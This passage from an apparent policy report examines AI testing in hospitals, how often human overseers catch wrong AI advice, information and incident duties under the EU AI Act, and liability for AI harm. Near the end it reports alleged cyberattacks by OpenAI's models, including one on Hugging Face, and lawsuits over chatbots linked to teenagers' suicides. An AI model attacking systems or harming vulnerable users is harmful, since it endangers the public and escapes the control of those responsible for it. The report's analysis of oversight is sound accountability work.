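Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test the models they used. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes their explanation that building a model takes much the same expertise as testing one. A rural hospital that buys a finished model may have nobody with that expertise, and the model may have been developed using data from very different patients.

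The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists other reasons the researchers suggested. Testing costs money and brings no direct financial reward. Some hospitals may underestimate the possible harm or think nobody requires them to test.

Small hospitals also have a statistical problem that money alone does not solve. Suppose a sepsis warning system detects 80% of cases, and a hospital wants to measure this to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence:

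cases needed = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 62

A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would need about 15 months of data. To get equally precise figures for a minority that makes up 10% of those cases, it would need about 620 cases in total, which would take more than 12 years. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to test for bias. Nong suggested that regional centres could give them technical help, as similar centres did when hospitals introduced electronic health records. These centres could also pool the hospitals' results.

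Local tests are worth this trouble because a model can perform far worse in a new hospital than its builder advertised, as the University of Michigan's hospital found with Epic's sepsis warning system.

An accuracy test can still miss harm that comes from how a hospital uses a correct prediction. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments, using characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Clinicians saw that this could harm the flagged patients, and the health system instead offered flexible times, video appointments and help with transport or childcare.

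The San Francisco tool might have been unfair even if it had predicted missed appointments perfectly, so someone had to check what happened to the patients it flagged. Hospitals were less likely to test models used for billing and outpatient follow-up than those used for inpatient care, although billing and follow-up models can also affect who gets treatment.

### Generative AI spread before hospitals had tested older models

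Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records system in 2024. They also checked whether users of predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after introduction. A third did none of these things. Of the hospitals in that group, 28% already used generative AI, compared with 40% of all hospitals with predictive models. The untested group's share of these early users was therefore:

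(0.326 × 0.282) ÷ 0.400 ≈ 23%

Nearly a quarter of the organisations had adopted generative AI before they routinely checked the older kind of AI. Generative AI is also harder to test, because anyone checking a summary of a consultation has to know what the doctor and patient said.

The hospitals that did all three checks were often slower to start using generative AI. They were as likely to be planning to use it within a year as to be using it already. They may have been cautious, or they may have been waiting for their software supplier to offer it.

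By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The most common use was listening to consultations and drafting the notes. The 77% includes tools outside the records system. Without those tools, which the 2024 figure left out, use rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

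Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that did not know whether they used predictive AI built into their records systems, whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. This difference may explain most of the apparent fall in use, from 71% of hospitals in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

Richwine and colleagues report on adoption but not on testing. The questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had tested for accuracy and bias on their own data, and who was accountable for evaluating the tools. None of its questions on AI asked whether a hospital had ever restricted or withdrawn a tool because of the results. A future survey should include that question, because a test protects patients only if somebody acts on a bad result.

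### How often supervisors accept wrong advice

Tests before use will not catch every error, so laws such as the AI Act also rely on a person to question individual outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how badly this can fail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

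| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These radiologists had the training and authority that the AI Act requires of a human overseer, so meeting that requirement does not ensure that the overseer catches errors.

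The radiologists also rejected correct advice. The very experienced group departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. If they behaved in the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their own accuracy would be:

(0.95 × 0.823) + (0.05 × 0.455) ≈ 80%

Accepting every suggestion would have given 95%. By this measure, the radiologists would improve on the AI only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. The comparison is unfair to them in some ways, because two radiologists can reasonably disagree about a rating, and some errors matter far more than others. Even so, a hospital should not assume that having a person review the AI's suggestions makes the result more accurate.

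Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that performs well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

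The mammogram study used a simulated product with many errors, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared assessments before patients saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment. They did little better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

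This is some evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But the comparison of notes did not measure how doctors handled wrong advice. If the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who trusted it completely and one who checked every line could have written similar notes. To measure oversight in a clinic, researchers would have to identify the chatbot's mistakes and count how many the doctors corrected.

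### Whether training and explanations help

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises evidence that explaining the reasons for AI advice does not reliably help people spot mistakes. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. Explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. People also deferred more when an answer was harder to check, and junior staff were more likely to agree with a mistake.

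A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look better without making it easier to check. The CV scorer might display the explanation that an applicant "lacks leadership experience", and a busy recruiter may accept this. If the tool listed the jobs it had counted and linked to the lines in the CV, the recruiter could see within seconds that it had missed a job. The evidence on deference suggests this would work better, but the software firm should test it with recruiters before relying on it.

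The evidence for training is also limited. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of AI that makes suggestions while a doctor talks to a patient, cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI training. Better average results do not show that trained doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes, since training could raise the average by teaching them to accept good advice more often. To show that they do, a trial would need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

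The same study found signs of over-reliance. During a live consultation, a doctor has less time to check a suggestion than someone working through a written case. A law that requires "competent" oversight should therefore cover how much time people have as well as what they know. A day's training will probably make little difference to a recruiter who has 40 seconds per application.

### What an oversight duty should require

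A survey or inspection can show that an organisation has a procedure, but that does not show that the procedure prevents harm. The hospital figures illustrate how limited this evidence is. The percentages, from Chang and colleagues, are for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Evidence | Share of hospitals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is accountable for testing | 97% | Whether they test anything |
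| The hospital has tested most or all models for accuracy | 71% | How good the tests were, and whether anyone acted on them |
| It monitors most or all models after introducing them | 58% | Whether it notices problems soon enough |
| Staff catch wrong outputs | Not in the survey | How many errors get through |
| Patients avoid harm | Not in the survey | How much difference the checks make |

Nearly every hospital had put someone in charge, but far fewer monitored most of their models. Among independent hospitals, only 38% did. An authority that asked only who was responsible would therefore greatly overestimate how much hospitals monitor their models.

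A better duty would require organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch. The retail chain could add 50 invented applications with deliberately wrong scores to its recruiters' normal work, so no real applicant would lose an interview. If the recruiters corrected ten, the catch rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the chain cannot rely on its recruiters to correct the tool. The test should also include correct scores, so that a recruiter who rejects every score does not look like a good overseer.

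The catch rate also affects where a legislator should place a duty. In the earlier invented comparison, closely supervised employers removed 56 of 100 units of harm, because their check was 70% effective and 80% of them carried it out. Recruiters may be better or worse than radiologists at catching errors. But if they caught 45.5%, like the very experienced radiologists, the check would remove far less:

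100 × 0.455 × 0.8 ≈ 36

This is less than the 48 units that the software firms' tests removed, and it costs five times as much. At the inexperienced radiologists' catch rate, employers would remove only 16 units. A legislator who does not know the catch rate should therefore not let human oversight replace tests of the product.

Small organisations will need help with these measurements. The software firm could supply the test applications, and a trade body or public centre could compare results across employers. If an authority leaves each small employer to design its own test, employers will probably submit many policies but few useful results.

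An organisation must also be able to stop using an AI tool. Hospitals that used any AI in 2025 used it for about nine tasks on average. A hospital may find it hard to stop using AI for one of these tasks if staff have forgotten the old procedure or the hospital has cut the staff who carried it out. The retail chain could try to fill one vacancy a year without its scorer, and record how long this takes and whom it interviews. If the chain cannot fill the vacancy in a reasonable time, its right to stop using the tool has little practical value. The exercise would also show whether the recruiters choose people the scorer would have rejected.

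## Passing information and liability between stages

A retailer that wants to test its CV scorer needs to know what the software firm expects the tool to do and where it tends to fail. The software firm needs similar information about the model from the laboratory. The laboratory cannot correct a fault in hiring decisions if nobody reports it. A firm at one stage can therefore fail to meet its duty because a firm at another stage did not share what it knew.

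### What firms must tell one another

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act contains the main duties to pass on information. For the hiring tool, they would work as follows:

| Information | From | To | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the model | Laboratory | Software firm | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
| Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement | Laboratory and other suppliers | Software firm | Article 25(4) |
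| Instructions for use | Software firm | Retail chain | Article 13 |
| Corrections and withdrawals | Software firm | Retail chain | Article 20 |
| Faults, risks and serious incidents | Retail chain | Software firm and, for risks and serious incidents, the national authority | Article 26(5) |
| Serious incidents | Software firm | National authority | Article 73 |
| Complaints that a model developer has broken the Act | Software firm | AI Office | Article 89(2) |

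The model's documentation must give the software firm a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The minimum list in Annex XII covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, release date, size, licence and training data, but not test results, which the laboratory has to record only for the authorities. The software firm could receive every item on the list and still not know how often the model misreads a CV. The laboratory may not know either, and it can withhold trade secrets.

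Model developers that sign the EU's voluntary code must keep the documentation current, provide it within 14 days of a product builder's request and keep old versions for ten years, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). An investigator could use the old versions to establish what a developer had told its customers at the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues think that a firm which merely puts an interface on an unmodified model has no right to the documentation. That reading is doubtful, because the Act's definition covers any firm that integrates a model into a system, but a developer could use it to refuse small customers the documentation.

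The software firm must give its own customers more information. Its instructions must state how accurate the tool is, what could make it less accurate, what data it needs, which changes the firm has already planned and how to collect the logs. They must also cover performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate". A regulator should always consider group performance figures appropriate for hiring tools, since an employer can hardly watch for unfair treatment without a figure to compare its own results with.

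None of these provisions requires the software firm to tell the laboratory about faults in the model. The written agreement under Article 25(4) covers only what the supplier gives the software firm. If 50 firms build hiring tools on the same model, each could find the same fault and correct its own product without telling the laboratory. Likewise, a software firm that catches a customer using its product for fraud has to inform the laboratory only if its contract with the laboratory requires it.

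Privacy law can also obstruct reports. The logs that would help the software firm find a fault may contain applicants' personal data, which data protection law requires employers to keep to a minimum. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, considers the AI Act and data protection law compatible if organisations replace names with codes or aggregate the records, but wants the authorities to issue joint guidance.

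### Reporting serious incidents

Builders of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a CV-scoring system could count.

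artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines. A builder must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. The first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the European Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

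Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. One fault in a hospital's AI scan reader could therefore lead to two kinds of report that go to different officials, and someone would have to compare them to notice the shared cause.

These duties have had no practical effect so far. The Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, though not Article 73 itself, so there will be nothing to report for hiring tools until December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template, which it prepared when it still expected the duty to take effect in August 2026.

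### When a model update makes a product worse

An invented case shows how the duties fit together. In March 2028, the laboratory replaces the model behind the CV scorer with one that does better on its general tests. The old version led the tool to reject 4% of well-qualified applicants with a career gap, but the new one raises this to 10%. The tool has 200 employers as customers, and each receives 50 such applications a month:

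extra wrongful rejections = 200 × 50 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 600 a month

The laboratory sees only its improved test scores. The retail chain would average two wrongful rejections a month before the update and five after it, but even with the old model, chance alone would produce five or more in about one month in twenty. The chain also seldom learns which rejected applicants were well qualified, and the applicants learn only that they were rejected.

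The software firm has the best chance of noticing. If it runs the same 1,000 test CVs through the tool every week, it will see errors rise from about 40 to about 100. The standard deviation is about six, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the firm noticed after a week, it could limit the number of people who lost a fair chance of a job to about 140. After six months, the number would be 3,600.

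The Act then requires the following steps, assuming the high-risk rules apply to the tool:

| Step | Time limit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory updates its documentation | None for telling customers; under the code, 14 days after a request | The software firm does not know that it should ask |
| The software firm detects the rise in errors | None, but it must monitor the tool throughout its life | It tested the tool only before selling it |
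| The software firm corrects, disables or withdraws the tool and informs employers | Immediately, once it has reason to think that the tool breaks the rules | No standard fixes how many errors are too many |
| Employers that have reason to see a risk to people's rights stop using the tool and inform the software firm and the authority | Without undue delay | They have nobody left to read the CVs |
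| The software firm reports a serious incident | 15 days, or two if the infringement is widespread | It treats the errors as a quality problem and not as discrimination |
| The authority asks the AI Office for information about the model that it could not get itself | 30 days for the AI Office to reply | The laboratory has deleted the old version |

The chain is weakest at the start, because the Act does not explicitly require the laboratory to warn its customers before it changes a model, and most of the later steps depend on somebody noticing the change. If the software firm first sold the tool before December 2027, the tool is exempt, and it is unclear whether the laboratory's update ends that exemption, so the firm may not have to take any of its steps.

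Evidence of what caused a serious incident can also disappear. Article 73 requires the software firm to inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and might obscure the cause. It does not restrict the laboratory in the same way, so the laboratory could replace the model again the following week.

Legislators could fix much of this at little cost by requiring laboratories to give 30 days' notice of a change, keep the old version available during that time and attach a version number to every answer. The software firm could then run its 1,000 test CVs on both versions before using the new one on any applicant. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with notice given afterwards.

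The software firm can also complain to the AI Office. It must identify the laboratory, describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the laboratory has broken and give its reasons. This is difficult for a firm that is complaining because the laboratory has told it too little. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer such a complaint, although it gives the office at most four months to respond to certain requests from national authorities. The firm can also complain only about breaches of the Act, and a laboratory that kept its documentation up to date while making its model worse at reading CVs has probably not broken any rule.

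### How contracts shift responsibility

Contracts can cover much that the Act leaves out, including notice of changes, fault reports and who pays when something goes wrong. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) describes product builders as the "squeezed middle". Their customers demand firm promises on issues like privacy and copyright, but the model developer may refuse to give the builders matching promises.

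Suppose the software firm pays the laboratory €60,000 a year, and the laboratory's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees. The software firm's contracts with the employers require it to pay for losses caused by errors in the tool. If the update costs the employers €500,000, the software firm recovers at most €60,000 from the laboratory and bears at least €440,000 itself, although the laboratory made the change. If the software firm goes bankrupt, the employers may not recover their losses.

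A small buyer has little chance of improving such terms. The laboratory might spend more on lawyers to negotiate an exception than it earns from the account. If the customer leaves, the laboratory loses almost nothing, but the customer has to adapt its product to another model and test everything again. The Australian regulator APRA reviewed the AI contracts of banks and insurers and found that even large firms struggle to negotiate better terms. A small employer has the same problem with the software firm, and may not know which terms to ask for.

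Customers should also ask why a builder chose its model. A&O Shearman warns that some builders may favour models in which they have a commercial interest, even if another would suit the task better. A contract can give the customer the right to see comparisons with other models, but a small customer would need help interpreting them.

The AI Office may publish model terms for contracts between builders of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These would save small firms the cost of drafting, but they are voluntary, and the provision mentions suppliers of tools, services, components and processes but not of models. A few compulsory terms would help more. If the law gave every product builder the right to be told of changes, receive version records and get help investigating incidents, a firm paying €60,000 a year would have the same protection as a bank.

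A contract usually determines only which of the firms that signed it bears the cost. The software firm cannot escape its duties to the regulator by assigning them to another firm. The exception is a company that sells another firm's high-risk system under its own name, since the Act lets the two agree on a different division of duties. People harmed by the product did not sign the contract, so they have to rely on liability law.

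### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that a company was careless. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this provision as evidence that unpredictable behaviour is no excuse.

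If a model update causes a hospital's scan reader to miss a tumour, the patient can sue the firm that built the scan reader. They can also sue the laboratory that developed the model, as the maker of a component, if the model made the product defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave the two to settle their shares. The laboratory can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A manufacturer can ordinarily also escape liability if the defect did not exist when it sold the product, but not if an update under its control caused the defect.

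Proving a claim is easier than before. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Some victims could therefore use breaches of the AI Act to support their claims.

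The directive applies to manufacturers and some sellers, so a patient who blames the hospital for using the scan reader badly must rely on national law. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the product. Compensation is available for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a job applicant who loses only the chance of a salary cannot claim under the directive.

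The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped that applicant. Teichmann explains that if a company had broken an AI Act rule designed to prevent the harm, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected applicants can still use discrimination law, which requires the employer to justify its decision once they show facts that suggest discrimination. But the software firm and the laboratory hold most of those facts.

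### Lawsuits over chatbots and hiring tools

Courts in North America have begun to apply general laws to each of the three stages. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Blycha and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had adopted the chatbot, and the passenger did not need to find out who had built it.

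In *Mobley v Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the vendor of the screening software instead of the employers. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that the claim could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The rulings show that a court can allow a claim against a product builder to proceed under a law written for employers, though neither decided whether the software discriminated.

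The best-known lawsuits over chatbot harm concern suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google over its alleged part in developing the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including the claims against Google and those that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a verdict on who was responsible.

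The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, and other families filed similar suits that November. OpenAI denied liability and argued that the boy had broken its terms of use. Because OpenAI made both the model and the product, the families do not have to prove which one failed. Their case would be harder if a small company had built the chatbot using OpenAI's model.

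California's government has since sued OpenAI over conduct at the model stage. Blycha and colleagues report that *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, follows several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The case is a few weeks old and the allegations are unproven. If the case succeeds, a court could penalise a laboratory for how it tested a model before release, and the AI Act may not cover such testing.

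### The limits of liability

These cases show the main advantage of liability. A legislator has to decide in advance which stage should carry a duty, whereas a court can look at what happened and ask who had control. This is useful when companies combine roles in ways nobody foresaw.

But a court normally acts only after someone has suffered harm, often takes years, and cannot undo a death by awarding compensation. The threat of a larger claim also gives a company little extra incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because it could not pay. Blycha and colleagues add that holding users of AI agents strictly liable could discourage people from using them at all if there is no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company. This would help a victim find someone to sue, but it would not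 establish whether the model, the product or the way an organisation used it had caused the harm.

Liability also works badly when a product makes a common harm more common. After the model update, the CV scorer wrongly rejected 10% of the applicants with career gaps, compared with 4% before. For any one of them, the probability that the update was the cause is:

(10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60%

In a court that asks whether something is more likely than not, all of these applicants could win, including the 40% whom the old version would have rejected anyway. If the update had raised the rate to only 7%, the probability would be:

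(7 − 4) ÷ 7 ≈ 43%

Then none of them could win on these figures alone, even though 300 people a month would have lost a fair chance because of the update. A regulator can avoid this problem by fining the software firm for failing to test the update, which does not require proof of what happened to any particular applicant.

Many of those applicants would never sue anyway, because each has lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. Collective lawsuits like the one against Workday can make small claims worth bringing, but they also require evidence of which version of the tool assessed each applicant. A rule requiring firms to record the model version used for each decision would therefore help both regulators and courts. A court could then presume against a firm that had not kept the record, so that firms could not improve their chances in court by keeping poor records.
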